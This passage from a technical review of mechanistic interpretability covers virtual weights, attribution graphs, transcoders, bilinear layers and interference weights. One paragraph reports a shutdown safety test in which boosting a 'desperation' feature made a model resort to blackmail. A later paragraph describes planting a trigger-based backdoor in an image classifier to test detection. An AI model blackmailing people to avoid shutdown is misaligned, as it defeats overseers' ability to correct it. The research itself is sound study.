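where the bracketed numbers are the layers. It compares the current token with the one before position $j$, using a product of four stored matrices from two different heads. Someone who examined only the first head's matrices would learn that it moves information forward by one position, but not that the model uses it to continue repeated text.

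To test the explanation, Elhage and colleagues multiplied this product by the token embeddings on both sides and computed the eigenvalues of the result. Positive eigenvalues mean, roughly, that tokens match themselves. The eigenvalues were overwhelmingly positive for the induction heads, as were those of the OV circuits that do the copying. The heads also continued repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually go together does not help.

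To search for composition, the team measured how large the product of two heads' matrices is compared with the matrices themselves. For K-composition the formula is

$$\frac{\big\|W_{QK}^{(2)}\big(W_{OV}^{(1)}\big)^{\top}\big\|}{\big\|W_{QK}^{(2)}\big\|\,\big\|W_{OV}^{(1)}\big\|},$$

where the bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. From this they subtracted the typical value for random matrices. Their original diagram showed K-composition with a single first-layer head and nothing else of note, but a bug in their software had distorted it. The corrected version has more composition. Two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

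V-composition combines two heads into a virtual attention head with its own attention pattern and OV matrix, $W_{OV}^{(1)}W_{OV}^{(2)}$. For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token can together move information from two tokens back. Removing all virtual heads from the two-layer model had little effect on its loss. Elhage and colleagues suspect that virtual heads matter more in larger models, partly because the number of possible head pairs grows with the square of the number of layers.

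### Expanded weights in image models

InceptionV1 has no residual stream, so any path between layers that are not adjacent goes through non-linear steps. *Visualizing Weights* deals with this by computing expanded weights, the products of the weight matrices along the way, with non-linear steps left out or replaced by the closest linear ones. Suppose a unit $p$ feeds two intermediate neurons through weights of 2 and −1, and these feed a neuron $q$ through weights of 3 and 2. The expanded weight from $p$ to $q$ adds up both paths:

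$$2\times 3 + (-1)\times 2 = 4.$$

Instead of multiplying the matrices, Voss and colleagues usually make a linearised copy of the model, for example by replacing each ReLU with a function that returns its input unchanged, and compute the gradient of $q$ with respect to $p$. This gradient is 4 on every input to the copy, whereas in the original network it depends on which ReLUs are active. A single gradient calculation gives the expanded weights into $q$ from every unit of an earlier layer, at every position.

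This method also doesn't require the researcher to know how the model's code stores its weights. If the code splits a convolution into two factors, the gradient combines them automatically. The Jacobian lens, by contrast, averages the gradients of the real model.

Expanded weights can reveal structure that the adjacent weights obscure. Neuron 208 in the layer mixed3b detects a black-and-white centre. Its strongest inputs from the previous layer, mixed3a, are several neurons that distinguish black and white from colour. Those weights show it as a combination of similar-looking detectors. *Visualizing Weights* also shows the neuron's 18 largest expanded weights from conv2d2, one layer further back. Together, these make the neuron respond to an absence of colour in the centre.

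The reason lies in the intermediate neurons. According to *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), nearly all the large weights into a black-and-white detector are negative and come from colour detectors. If a colour detector has a weight of −0.5 to a black-and-white detector, and that detector has a weight of 0.8 to the centre of neuron 208's window, the expanded weight along that path is −0.5 × 0.8 = −0.4. Many such paths add up to a simple pattern in which colour in the centre inhibits the neuron. This pattern is a simplification, because once one colour has silenced a black-and-white detector, a second colour has no further effect on it.

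The most common use of expanded weights is to skip bottleneck layers. A bottleneck fits a lot of information into few channels, so its neurons are often polysemantic, which makes the weights into them hard to interpret. Voss and colleagues find it more helpful to connect the layer after the bottleneck to the wider layer before it. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* does this for the branches of mixed3a and mixed3b in which a 1 by 1 convolution is followed by a 5 by 5 one. It treats the two as factors of a single weight matrix, even though there is a ReLU between them. Its pictures of the weights between neurons in these branches therefore show values from the product of the two, which the network doesn't store.

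When Voss and colleagues expand weights across several layers, the resulting grids often have smooth shapes that resemble pictures of electron orbitals. They say that this smoothness is typical but that they don't know how to interpret it.

### Do these connections predict what a feature does?

If virtual weights describe real connections, they should help predict the effect of changing a unit. Goel, Kauvar and Turner tested this and reported preliminary results in a short note in the May 2026 edition of *Circuits Updates*.

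Two features of a cross-layer transcoder, A and B, both seemed to represent green. They were active on the same token of the question "What is the color of grass?", they had similar top passages, and direct projection gave green-related tokens for both. But suppressing feature B changed the model's answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing feature A did not change the answer.

The researchers then ranked the connections from A and B to later features using a measure called TWERA, which scales each virtual weight by how the two features are active together on ordinary text. Feature A connected to features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes, and feature B to features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". This suggested that A should matter for questions about hex codes. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green and suppressed A, the answer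 changed from 00FF00, which is green, to 0000FF, which is blue.

For a more systematic test, they collected 10 groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, exactly one feature changed the model's answer to a certain prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates from most to least likely to be that feature, using different information each time. The score was the correct feature's rank, rescaled so that 0 means first place and 1 means last. Random guessing would average 0.5.

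| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Top passages | 0.457 |
| Top passages and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Top passages and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With the usual labels alone, the model did only slightly better than chance. The later features helped more than the promoted tokens did, but even the best score was poor, equivalent to an average rank of about 2.1 in a group of four, compared with 2.5 for guessing. Ten groups is a small sample, and the researchers chose them because the usual labels looked alike. Since TWERA uses activations as well as weights, the experiment doesn't show how well raw virtual weights would have done.

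Goel and colleagues also tried the method on a safety test in which an AI assistant learns that it is about to be shut down and could blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses. Only one of several features related to desperation connected to features for acting on it, while the others connected to features for discussing it. Strengthening that feature made the model resort to blackmail, but strengthening any of the others did not.

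## Why multiplied-out weights fail across non-linear layers

Multiplying the weights along a path gives the exact strength of the connection only if the path is linear. If the path passes through a ReLU neuron, a single number can't describe the connection both when that neuron is on and when it is off.

In the previous section's example with neurons A, B and C, suppose that the virtual weight from C to B is 2 instead of 4. A's total effect on B is then 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 when C is on and 1 when C is off. The expanded weight is also 5, so it is exact as long as C stays on. If C is on for half of all inputs, A's average effect is 3, but its effect is not 3 on any single input.

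### When an expanded weight is an average

Suppose that unit $p$ affects unit $q$ only through a layer of ReLU neurons. Neuron $k$ receives a weight of $w_k$ from $p$ and has a weight of $v_k$ to $q$. On input $x$, the gradient of $q$ with respect to $p$ is

$$\sum_k s_k(x)\,w_k v_k,$$

where $s_k(x)$ is 1 if neuron $k$ is on and 0 if it is off. The expanded weight sets every $s_k$ to 1. To get the average gradient, we replace each $s_k$ with the fraction of inputs on which that neuron is on. If the fraction is 0.3 for every neuron, the average gradient is 0.3 times the expanded weight, and the constant factor makes no difference to someone who only wants to compare connections.

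With two or more ReLU layers, a path is open only when every neuron along it is on. The expanded weight equals the average gradient, up to a constant factor, if all neurons fire equally often and independently of one another. In a network with a residual stream, some paths pass through fewer ReLUs than others, so each path needs its own factor. This is why the average in the first example is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 rather than half of 5.

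Neurons in real networks don't all fire equally often. Suppose $p$ reaches $q$ through two neurons. The first is on for 90% of inputs, and the weights along its path multiply to 1. The second is on for 1% of inputs, and the weights along its path multiply to −3. The expanded weight is 1 − 3 = −2, but the average gradient is 0.9 − 0.03 = 0.87, so the expanded weight has the wrong sign.

Neurons also aren't active independently of each other. Suppose a path runs through two neurons that are each active for half of inputs. The path is open for a quarter of inputs if the neurons are independent, for half if they are always active together, and for none if they are never active together. The sending unit also influences which neurons are active. In the first example, A excites C, so C might be active for 10% of all inputs but for 80% of those where A is active. A's average effect on B is then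 1.4 over all inputs and 4.2 over the inputs where A is active.

### Effects that cancel

An average can also be correct and still hide the connection. The function

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

is the absolute value of $x$. One neuron has an incoming weight of 1 and the other of −1, and both have an outgoing weight of 1, so the expanded weight is 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0. The true gradient is 1 when $x$ is positive and −1 when it is negative. If both are equally common, the average really is zero, even though $y$ depends on nothing but $x$.

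*Visualizing Weights* reports the same failure in InceptionV1. Neuron 345 in the layer mixed3b detects boundaries between objects, partly from places where fine texture meets a smooth area. It gets this information from high-low frequency detectors, neurons that respond to fine texture (high frequency) on one side and smoothness (low frequency) on the other. Some of them respond when the texture is on the left and others when it is on the right, and the boundary detector responds to either kind.

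In a simplified version, let $l$ and $r$ be the amounts of fine texture on the left and right. One detector computes $\text{ReLU}(l-r)$, another computes $\text{ReLU}(r-l)$, and the boundary detector adds their outputs to get $|l-r|$. Texture on the left excites the first detector and inhibits the second, so the expanded weight from left texture to the boundary detector is $1 - 1 = 0$. The same is true of texture on the right.

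In the real network, neuron 89 of the layer conv2d2 strongly influences the high-low frequency detectors that feed neuron 345, a boundary detector. But the expanded weights from neuron 89 to 345 capture hardly any of this influence. Someone who ranked connections by expanded weight would discard this one, even though fine texture can excite or inhibit the boundary detector, depending on what is next to the texture.

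### Three ways to separate the cases

*Visualizing Weights* names three techniques for such connections but leaves the details to a later article. The simplest is to take the gradient on one example. For an image with more texture on the left, the gradient of $|l-r|$ is 1 with respect to $l$ and −1 with respect to $r$. These values are exact for any image that activates the same neurons, but their signs are wrong for an image with more texture on the right.

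Another technique is to find the largest achievable gradient, the "best case" for excitation. For $l$ this is 1, which proves that the connection exists. But this maximum doesn't show that $l$ can also inhibit the detector, so we would have to find the smallest gradient as well. The search is also hard in a large network, because $n$ intermediate neurons have up to $2^n$ on-off patterns, many of which no input can produce. The input that achieves the maximum might also look nothing like a photograph.

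The last option is to compute the gradient on many examples and factor the results into a few typical cases. Here every image gives either (1, −1) or (−1, 1), so factoring would find one pattern, a contrast between left and right, that occurs with both signs. This is the most informative of the three options, but it requires a collection of images and misses any case that never occurs in the collection, a problem that studying weights was partly meant to avoid.

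### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs apply the single-example approach to a whole language model. Ameisen and colleagues run the model on one prompt and use a cross-layer transcoder to describe what the MLP blocks do. They then freeze the remaining non-linear parts by treating the attention patterns and normalisation denominators as constants. They add the transcoder's errors on that prompt to the graph as extra nodes, so that the graph's activations and outputs match the original model's exactly.

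With everything else frozen, the input to a feature $t$ is a plain sum over earlier nodes,

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

and each term is an edge of the graph. The weight $w_{s\to t}$ covers the direct path through the residual stream and the paths through the frozen attention heads. Opposite effects are less likely to cancel in such a graph, because usually only one of two opposing features is active on a given prompt, and an inactive feature has no outgoing edges.

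For example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features that promote the word's first letter, and these in turn activate features that promote "DAG". Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. Pruning typically removes about nine in ten nodes and leaves a graph that explains 20% less of the behaviour.

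Ameisen and colleagues compare the frozen model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate farther from that point. They describe the field's goal as a circuit with interpretable units and connections that hold globally, and they acknowledge that attribution graphs hold only locally.

### What freezing leaves out

When attention is frozen, the attribution graph cannot show why a head attended to one position and not another. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output, which show only that the model copied the name. They don't show how it found the name, which an induction head of the kind described in the previous section would do through its attention scores. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question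 about the year the Second World War ended, the graph connects the letter B to the answer "B" but doesn't show how the model determined that B was correct.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) filled much of this gap. If we write the stream at each of two positions as a sum of features, the attention score between the positions becomes a sum with one term for every pair of features. In the "Sally" example, the largest terms came from heads that attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers prevented these heads from matching the "name of an aunt or uncle" features, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested typical names for aunts.

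This method explains the attention scores but not the competition between positions that softmax creates. A head may attend to "Sally" partly because something else lowered the scores of other words, and researchers still have to look for such effects by hand. The number of possible chains of attention heads between two transcoder features also grows exponentially with the number of layers between them, so Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders at every layer to break up the chains. As a result, effects through the MLP blocks are no longer linear, and the attributions may be even more specific to the prompt.

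The attribution graph also omits inactive features, even when they are important to explaining an answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar people suppress them. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, it matters that these "can't answer" features are off, but the graph doesn't show them. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

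Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether changes have the same effects in the frozen model as in the original. They made the same change to a feature in both models and compared the effects on the stream. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The direction got worse gradually, but the size of the effect could be badly wrong, especially with larger transcoders. The team suspects that frozen normalisation is the cause, because the original model divides a larger stream by a larger number. An edge between neighbouring layers is therefore fairly good evidence about the original model, and much stronger evidence than a prediction many layers ahead.

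### A transcoder with the wrong mechanism

Some of the disagreement may come from the transcoder itself. Olah (2025) demonstrates this in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* with the absolute value function, applied to each input coordinate separately. A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs learned almost exactly the right features, $\text{ReLU}(x_i)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x_i)$. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical, with a 1 in the first three coordinates and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder now learned an additional feature that activated for this one input and produced the whole output for it. The sparsity penalty favours one active feature over three, but the original network has no such feature.

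The difference is visible in the Jacobian. For a ReLU layer, the Jacobian on a given input is the gradient formula from the start of this section, written out for all pairs of inputs and outputs at once:

$$J(x) = \sum_k s_k(x)\,v_k w_k^{\top}.$$

Here $w_k$ and $v_k$ are the vectors of incoming and outgoing weights of neuron $k$. Olah points out that reordering or rescaling the neurons leaves this sum unchanged, and that the sum also records which neurons are on together. On the repeated input, the original network's Jacobian is diagonal, because each output depends only on the matching input coordinate. In the transcoder's Jacobian, each of the three outputs appears to depend on all three coordinates.

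When Olah added a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians, the extra feature disappeared. Olah describes the note as preliminary and doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in a real model, where superposition would blur the Jacobian.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a further weakness of cross-layer transcoders: they can rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of one-step circuits. The paper used a toy model of logical functions whose true circuit was known. The output stays the same, but the intermediate steps disappear, much as the chain of Copenhagen features did in the earlier example.

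### Exact for one input or approximate for all

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) splits each connection between transcoder features into a virtual weight, which is the same for every input, and a term that depends on the input. Researchers have to choose between the virtual weight, which doesn't show when the connection matters, and the product of the two terms, which is exact for one prompt, at least within the frozen model, but may be zero on the next.

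The same trade-off applies to all the methods so far. For a network with ReLUs or similar functions, a short linear description of a multi-step effect is either exact only for inputs that turn on the same neurons or approximate for all inputs. A separate description for each on-off pattern would cover all inputs exactly, but the list would be far too long to read.

### Layers that multiply instead of switching

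Another option is to change the architecture. A bilinear layer is a gated layer like Llama's without the SiLU, so each neuron simply multiplies two weighted sums of the input:

$$a = (x\cdot g)\,(x\cdot u).$$

This is still non-linear, because doubling the input quadruples the output. But nothing switches on or off, and the same formula holds for every input.

A bilinear version of the simplified boundary detector needs only one neuron, with $g = u = (1, -1)$. It computes

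$$(l-r)^2 = l^2 - 2lr + r^2 = \begin{pmatrix} l & r\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}l\\r\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix contains a weight for each pair of inputs. The entries of 1 mean that texture on either side excites the detector, and the entries of −1 mean that texture on both sides at once reduces its output. This information cancelled out of the expanded weights, but we can read it from the matrix without choosing an input. The effect of $l$ still depends on $r$, so there is no single weight from $l$ to the output, but the matrix shows exactly how the effect depends on $r$.

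Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, use this property to analyse whole layers. Such a matrix exists for every output of the layer, and stacking the matrices gives a three-dimensional array, or third-order tensor, that describes the layer completely. To study one output direction, such as the score for the digit 5, they add up the matrices in the matching proportions to get a symmetric matrix $Q$. They then split $Q$ into eigenvectors $v_i$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, so that the output is

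$$x^{\top}Qx = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i\cdot x)^2.$$

Each eigenvector is a pattern in the input. Its eigenvalue determines whether the pattern raises or lowers the output, and by how much. In the boundary example, the only non-zero eigenvalue is 2, and its eigenvector is the contrast $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$.

In a small classifier of handwritten digits, only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were large, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. The top eigenvectors for the digit 5 looked like its horizontal top stroke in different positions. Models trained without added noise had eigenvectors concentrated on odd pixels near the edge of the image, a sign of overfitting. Without running the model, the researchers used these patterns to design changes to images that made it misclassify them.

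Pearce and colleagues also tried a puzzle with a known answer. The challenge was to work out the rule a classifier had learned, which was to output "true" for images that resemble one particular handwritten 1 or its negative. In a bilinear model trained on the same task, a single eigenvalue stood out, and its eigenvector was the target image. The formula squares the match, so the image and its negative both score high. This is another case in which two opposite effects would have cancelled in an expanded weight. But the method couldn't solve the original puzzle because that network wasn't bilinear.

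### Bilinear layers in language models

The inputs and outputs of an MLP block inside a transformer are not pixels or digit labels, so Pearce and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders before and after the block and wrote the tensor in terms of the autoencoders' features. In a six-layer model of children's stories, they found an output feature that promotes words such as "good" after a negation. Its largest weights were for pairs of a negation feature ("not", "never") and a feature that promotes words such as "bad". Neither kind of feature had much weight on its own, so the output depends on the two together, which an expanded weight from "not" alone could not express.

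The researchers chose this circuit by hand. In a broader test on three models with up to 335 million parameters, two eigenvectors were usually enough to predict how strongly an output feature fired when it was active, with a correlation above 0.75 for most features. But the result depended heavily on the autoencoder. Training an autoencoder for 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. So reading the tensor, which is computed entirely from the weights, still depends on features learned from a collection of text.

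Stacking bilinear layers creates a different problem, because each layer doubles the number of inputs that can be multiplied together. Two layers involve products of up to four inputs, and three layers up to eight. With 256 inputs, writing out the eight-way interactions for a single output would take about 18 billion billion numbers. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) avoid writing out this array by working through the layers one at a time while tracking how each affects the whole. In a three-layer classifier of house-number digits, they could remove about 70% of the internal dimensions without losing accuracy. The first two layers turned out to be almost linear, which analysing each layer separately had not revealed. The model was 85.4% accurate, compared with 87.3% for an ordinary ReLU network of the same depth.

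Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, built on this to develop a measure that compares two networks from their weights alone and ignores reordering, rescaling and other changes that don't affect the function. They tested it on a model with a backdoor. During training, they added a small black diamond to 10% of the images and labelled those images 9. The model learned to output 9 for 96% of images with the diamond and still performed normally on images without it.

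The researchers then measured how sharply each method distinguished between versions of the model from before and after the backdoor, where zero means not at all. Comparing outputs on clean images gave 0.09. The weight-based measure gave 0.24, or 0.43 for the part of the tensor that determines the digit 9. Comparing outputs on images with the diamond gave 0.62, but a tester who doesn't know the trigger can't make that comparison. The weight-based measure requires an earlier version of the model, and it detects a change more reliably than it identifies the components responsible.

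### What bilinear layers cost

These results matter more because bilinear models do not perform much worse than standard ones. Pearce and colleagues found that SwiGLU, the gated layer used in Llama and many other models, reached the same loss as the bilinear layer with 6% less data. With equal training time, the losses were nearly identical (1.336 for SwiGLU and 1.337 for the bilinear layer). *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) notes that bilinear layers lag behind in some settings, and proposes a modified activation function to close the gap while keeping the readable structure of the weights.

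In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs (2026) trained language models with about 500 million parameters and found almost no difference between bilinear and SwiGLU layers. Analysing a whole transformer in this way also requires replacing softmax attention, and the version with both changes needed about 4% more training data. The gap was much larger in smaller models, possibly because the training settings had been tuned for ordinary attention at that size. Riggs's overall estimate for the new attention ranges from 15% worse to 10% better. Nobody in this line of work has reported a test at the scale of the leading models.

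Existing models can also be converted. Pearce and colleagues gradually removed the non-linear function from the gates of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, while continuing to train it on 400 million tokens. Its loss ended up about 0.05 higher than that of a copy given the same extra training without the change, and the gap was still shrinking. But the training also changes the weights, so the resulting tensors describe the converted model exactly but describe the original TinyLlama only to the extent that the two still work the same way.

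## Large virtual weights that serve no purpose

The virtual weight between two units may be meaningless even when both units have clear labels and no non-linear step lies between them. When features are in superposition in the residual stream, their vectors overlap, and each overlap acts as a connection. Some of these connections are large but don't improve the network's predictions, or even make them worse.

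### Five features in two dimensions

Suppose a network has to pass five features unchanged through a stream with only two dimensions. Ideally, each feature would connect to itself with a strength of 1 and to the other four with a strength of 0. We can give each feature a vector of length 1 and space the five vectors evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. If each feature is written to the stream and read from it with the same vector, the virtual weight between two features is the cosine of the angle between them:

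$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.31 & -0.81 & -0.81 & 0.31\\ 0.31 & 1 & 0.31 & -0.81 & -0.81\\ -0.81 & 0.31 & 1 & 0.31 & -0.81\\ -0.81 & -0.81 & 0.31 & 1 & 0.31\\ 0.31 & -0.81 & -0.81 & 0.31 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The weights of 0.31 and −0.81 connect features that have nothing to do with each other. No other choice of vectors would get rid of them all, because a matrix that passes through two dimensions has a rank of at most 2, and the identity matrix we want has a rank of 5. For $n$ vectors of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, the average square of the unwanted weights is at least

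$$\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)},$$

which is 0.375 here. The five evenly spaced vectors already reach this minimum, so by this measure another arrangement could only move the unwanted weights around. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, review lower bounds of this kind.

A ReLU can remove most of the interference between features. Suppose each reader has a bias of −0.31. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, the ReLUs output 0.69 for feature 1 and zero for the rest. But if features 1 and 3 are both active with a value of 1, the outputs for the five features are 0, 0.31, 0, 0 and 0. Both active features are lost, and the only nonzero output is for feature 2, which is inactive.

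Training can leave such mistakes uncorrected if the features rarely occur together. Shi and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which two features share one dimension. As the features become rarer, a ReLU reader recovers both almost perfectly, while any linear reader leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

### Weight superposition

The same thing happens to connections between different features. Olah called it weight superposition in a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023). Suppose that two layers each hold five features in two dimensions, arranged as above, and that the network needs only one connection, with a strength of 1, from feature 1 in the earlier layer to feature 1 in the later layer. The stored matrix between the layers has just four entries. If it is built from the vectors of those two features, the virtual weight from earlier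 feature $k$ to later feature $l$ is

$$(x_1\cdot x_k)\,(y_1\cdot y_l),$$

where the $x$ vectors belong to the earlier layer and the $y$ vectors to the later one. Feature 3 in the earlier layer therefore excites feature 3 in the later layer with a strength of −0.81 × −0.81 = 0.65. One useful connection has produced 24 others, and someone who saw only the 0.65 might take it for a discovery.

Unwanted weights can also help. If the network needs a positive connection between the two features numbered 3, 0.65 of it is already there. Olah noticed this constructive interference between weights but thought that overlaps between features were always harmful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that overlaps can also help when features tend to occur together. If "rain" and "umbrella" often appear in the same text, for example, an overlap lets evidence for one strengthen the other.

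A mathematical method for undoing the compression might recover the connections the network needs. Compressed sensing, which reconstructs a long list of mostly zero values from a few measurements, is an obvious candidate. But it requires the compression to be linear, which Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) doubt in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. Suppose two features share one dimension, pointing in opposite directions, and the network has to double both. A single stored weight of 2 does this, whereas adding the weights of 2 needed for each feature would give 4.

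### Two definitions of an interference weight

Olah and colleagues use the name "interference weights" for the connections that exist only because features share dimensions. They offer two definitions. One compares each virtual weight $U_{ij}$ with an ideal weight $U^*_{ij}$, roughly the value it would have if every pair of features could have its own independent weight. The interference is the difference:

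$$U_{ij} - U^*_{ij}.$$

The other definition uses the loss $L$ and measures how much it rises when a researcher sets one virtual weight to zero:

$$\Delta L(U_{ij}) = L(\text{without } U_{ij}) - L(\text{with } U_{ij}).$$

If the loss rises, the weight is real. If it falls or stays the same, the weight is interference.

The two definitions can give different answers. If a virtual weight is 0.7 and its ideal value is 0.5, then 0.2 of it is interference under the first definition, but under the second the whole weight is real as long as removing it raises the loss. The first definition also has the odd consequence that a missing connection can count as interference, because a model with room for every connection might learn some that the original lacks.

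The loss definition avoids this, but whether it counts a weight as interference depends on how often each combination of features occurs in the data. In the five-feature example, the weight of 0.31 from feature 1 to feature 2 is useful when both are active, because it offsets the bias of −0.31. When features 1 and 3 are active, the same weight helps produce the false output for feature 2.

### Real and useless weights of the same size

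In their simplest toy model, Olah and colleagues passed 100 features through 20 dimensions, with each feature active on 2% of inputs. The model has 10,000 virtual weights, but it needs only the 100 that connect a feature to itself. When they trained two copies from different random starts, the needed weights were clearly positive in both, while the other weights were unrelated between copies. After longer training, the needed weights agreed perfectly, but the other weights still did not agree.

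Here one could simply ignore the small weights, but real models are less convenient. Bricken and colleagues had found a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, whose weights to relevant tokens overlapped in size with its weights to irrelevant ones. Olah and colleagues therefore built a harder toy model, which passes 128 features through 16 dimensions and has to learn the function

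$$y = \text{ReLU}(Ax - 0.1).$$

The matrix $A$ divides the features into eight groups of 16. Features in different groups are not connected, and within a group about one in ten possible connections is present, with a random strength between 0 and 1. That makes about 205 useful connections among 16,384 virtual weights. In the trained model, the real weights and the interference weights overlapped heavily in size, so no cut-off could separate them.

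This toy model shows that superposition alone can produce such an overlap, but not how common the overlap is. The researchers had to search for settings that produced both the overlap and realistic differences between training runs, and the resemblance to real models didn't last when they trained to convergence.

Another of their toy models had two groups of 100 features, and features from different groups were never active at the same time. The weights between the groups varied more than those within a group, and some were very large and negative. A likely reason is that a negative weight does no harm if the receiving feature should be off anyway. Interpreting these weights as important inhibition would be a mistake, because they never change an output.

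### "IN" and "utions"

Until 2026, the evidence from real language models was indirect. Researchers had found that many large virtual weights connected features that were never active together in millions of tokens, but those connections might have mattered in rarer text. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson measured how such weights affected the loss of a trained transformer.

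Their model has one layer, a 256-dimensional stream, four attention heads and 1,024 neurons. It handles 4,096 different tokens at up to 1,024 positions, and a transcoder with 4,096 features stands in for the neurons. Its 2.9 million parameters expand into about 331 million virtual weights, in the six families described earlier:

| Connection | Number of weights |
|---|---|
| Tokens and positions to features | 21.0 million |
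| Tokens and positions to logits | 21.0 million |
| Features to logits | 16.8 million |
| Tokens and positions to features, through a head | 83.9 million |
| Tokens and positions to logits, through a head | 83.9 million |
| Pairs of tokens or positions to attention scores | 104.9 million |

The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the token "E" follows the token "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to any logit goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. The model still gets the word right because other contributions outweigh it. Each of the three main paths to the output raises a different wrong token most (" Mrs", "ely" and "ATION"), but all three also raise "E" fairly strongly, so "E" gets the highest logit.

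This example is good evidence for interference because the weight connects two pieces of text, so a badly labelled neuron or a faulty transcoder feature can't explain it.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues score each weight in two ways. Effectiveness is the size of the weight's effect on the model's output probabilities, and helpfulness is its effect on the loss.

For effectiveness, let $a$ be the list of amounts that a weight adds to each logit, and $p$ the probabilities the model gives to the tokens. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the measure uses the variance of $a$, with each token counted in proportion to its probability:

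$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}_p(a)\big].$$

The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the text. The formula estimates how far the output distribution moves when the weight is removed. If a weight $w$ goes directly to the logit of token $j$ from a unit with activation $s$, this becomes

$$\tfrac12\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big].$$

A large weight can therefore have a tiny effect if its target is always implausible. If the sending unit has an activation of 1, a weight of 3 to a token with a probability of 0.01% scores about 0.00045, while a weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 30% scores 0.105, over 200 times as much.

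Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed, which is the loss definition of interference again. For a weight that goes directly to a logit, it is the average of

$$\log\big(1-p_j(1-e^{-sw})\big) + sw\,[\,j\text{ is the correct token}\,],$$

where the bracket is 1 if token $j$ comes next and 0 if it doesn't. Take the weight of 1 again, with token $j$ at 30%. If $j$ is wrong, removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.21. If $j$ is right, removing it raises the loss by 0.79. The weight is helpful overall if $j$ is right more than about 21% of the time in such contexts. "Utions" is right 0% of the time after "IN", so a positive weight to it can only be harmful.

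For weights that go to features or attention scores, the calculation passes through further non-linear steps. A single weight also usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so it takes a lot of text to tell whether it helps on average. The researchers computed effectiveness for all 331 million weights on about 537 million tokens, but measured helpfulness mostly on samples.

### What the scores reveal

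When the weights from "IN" are sorted by effectiveness, "utions" ranks far down the list, with a score about a thousand times lower than the top scores. "T" ranks first and "E" second, and the other tokens near the top are also capital letters that could plausibly continue a word.

A weight's size sometimes does reflect its usefulness. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights help the model by making tokens that begin Chinese characters more likely. But for a feature that responds to the ends of French words, the largest weights go to Arabic script. Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size moves these down the list, but some harmful weights stay near the top among the helpful ones.

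A third feature fires on line breaks in lists of declarations in computer code. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but positional information reaches the feature both directly and through attention, and the two contributions almost cancel. The large weights therefore wrongly suggest that the feature depends on where a line break occurs. The line-break token itself has only a weak positive weight, while other whitespace tokens have strong negative ones.

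The most effective weights explain the feature better. The signal from attention that the text is code is about equally strong at line breaks and at other whitespace, and the negative weights stop the feature from firing on the other whitespace. Someone who read only the largest positive weights would miss this inhibition, which is the important part of the mechanism.

To test this more widely, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights across the whole range of effectiveness. The least effective had almost no influence on the loss, those in the middle were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In each of the six families, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. A very effective weight in this model is therefore probably worth interpreting, but we can't tell from effectiveness which of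 the many weights in the middle are helpful.

### Too many useful weights

If most virtual weights were interference, removing them might leave a model small enough to read. Turner and colleagues tried this by removing the least effective weights first and measuring the loss on new text in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The full model's loss is 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for giving every token equal probability.

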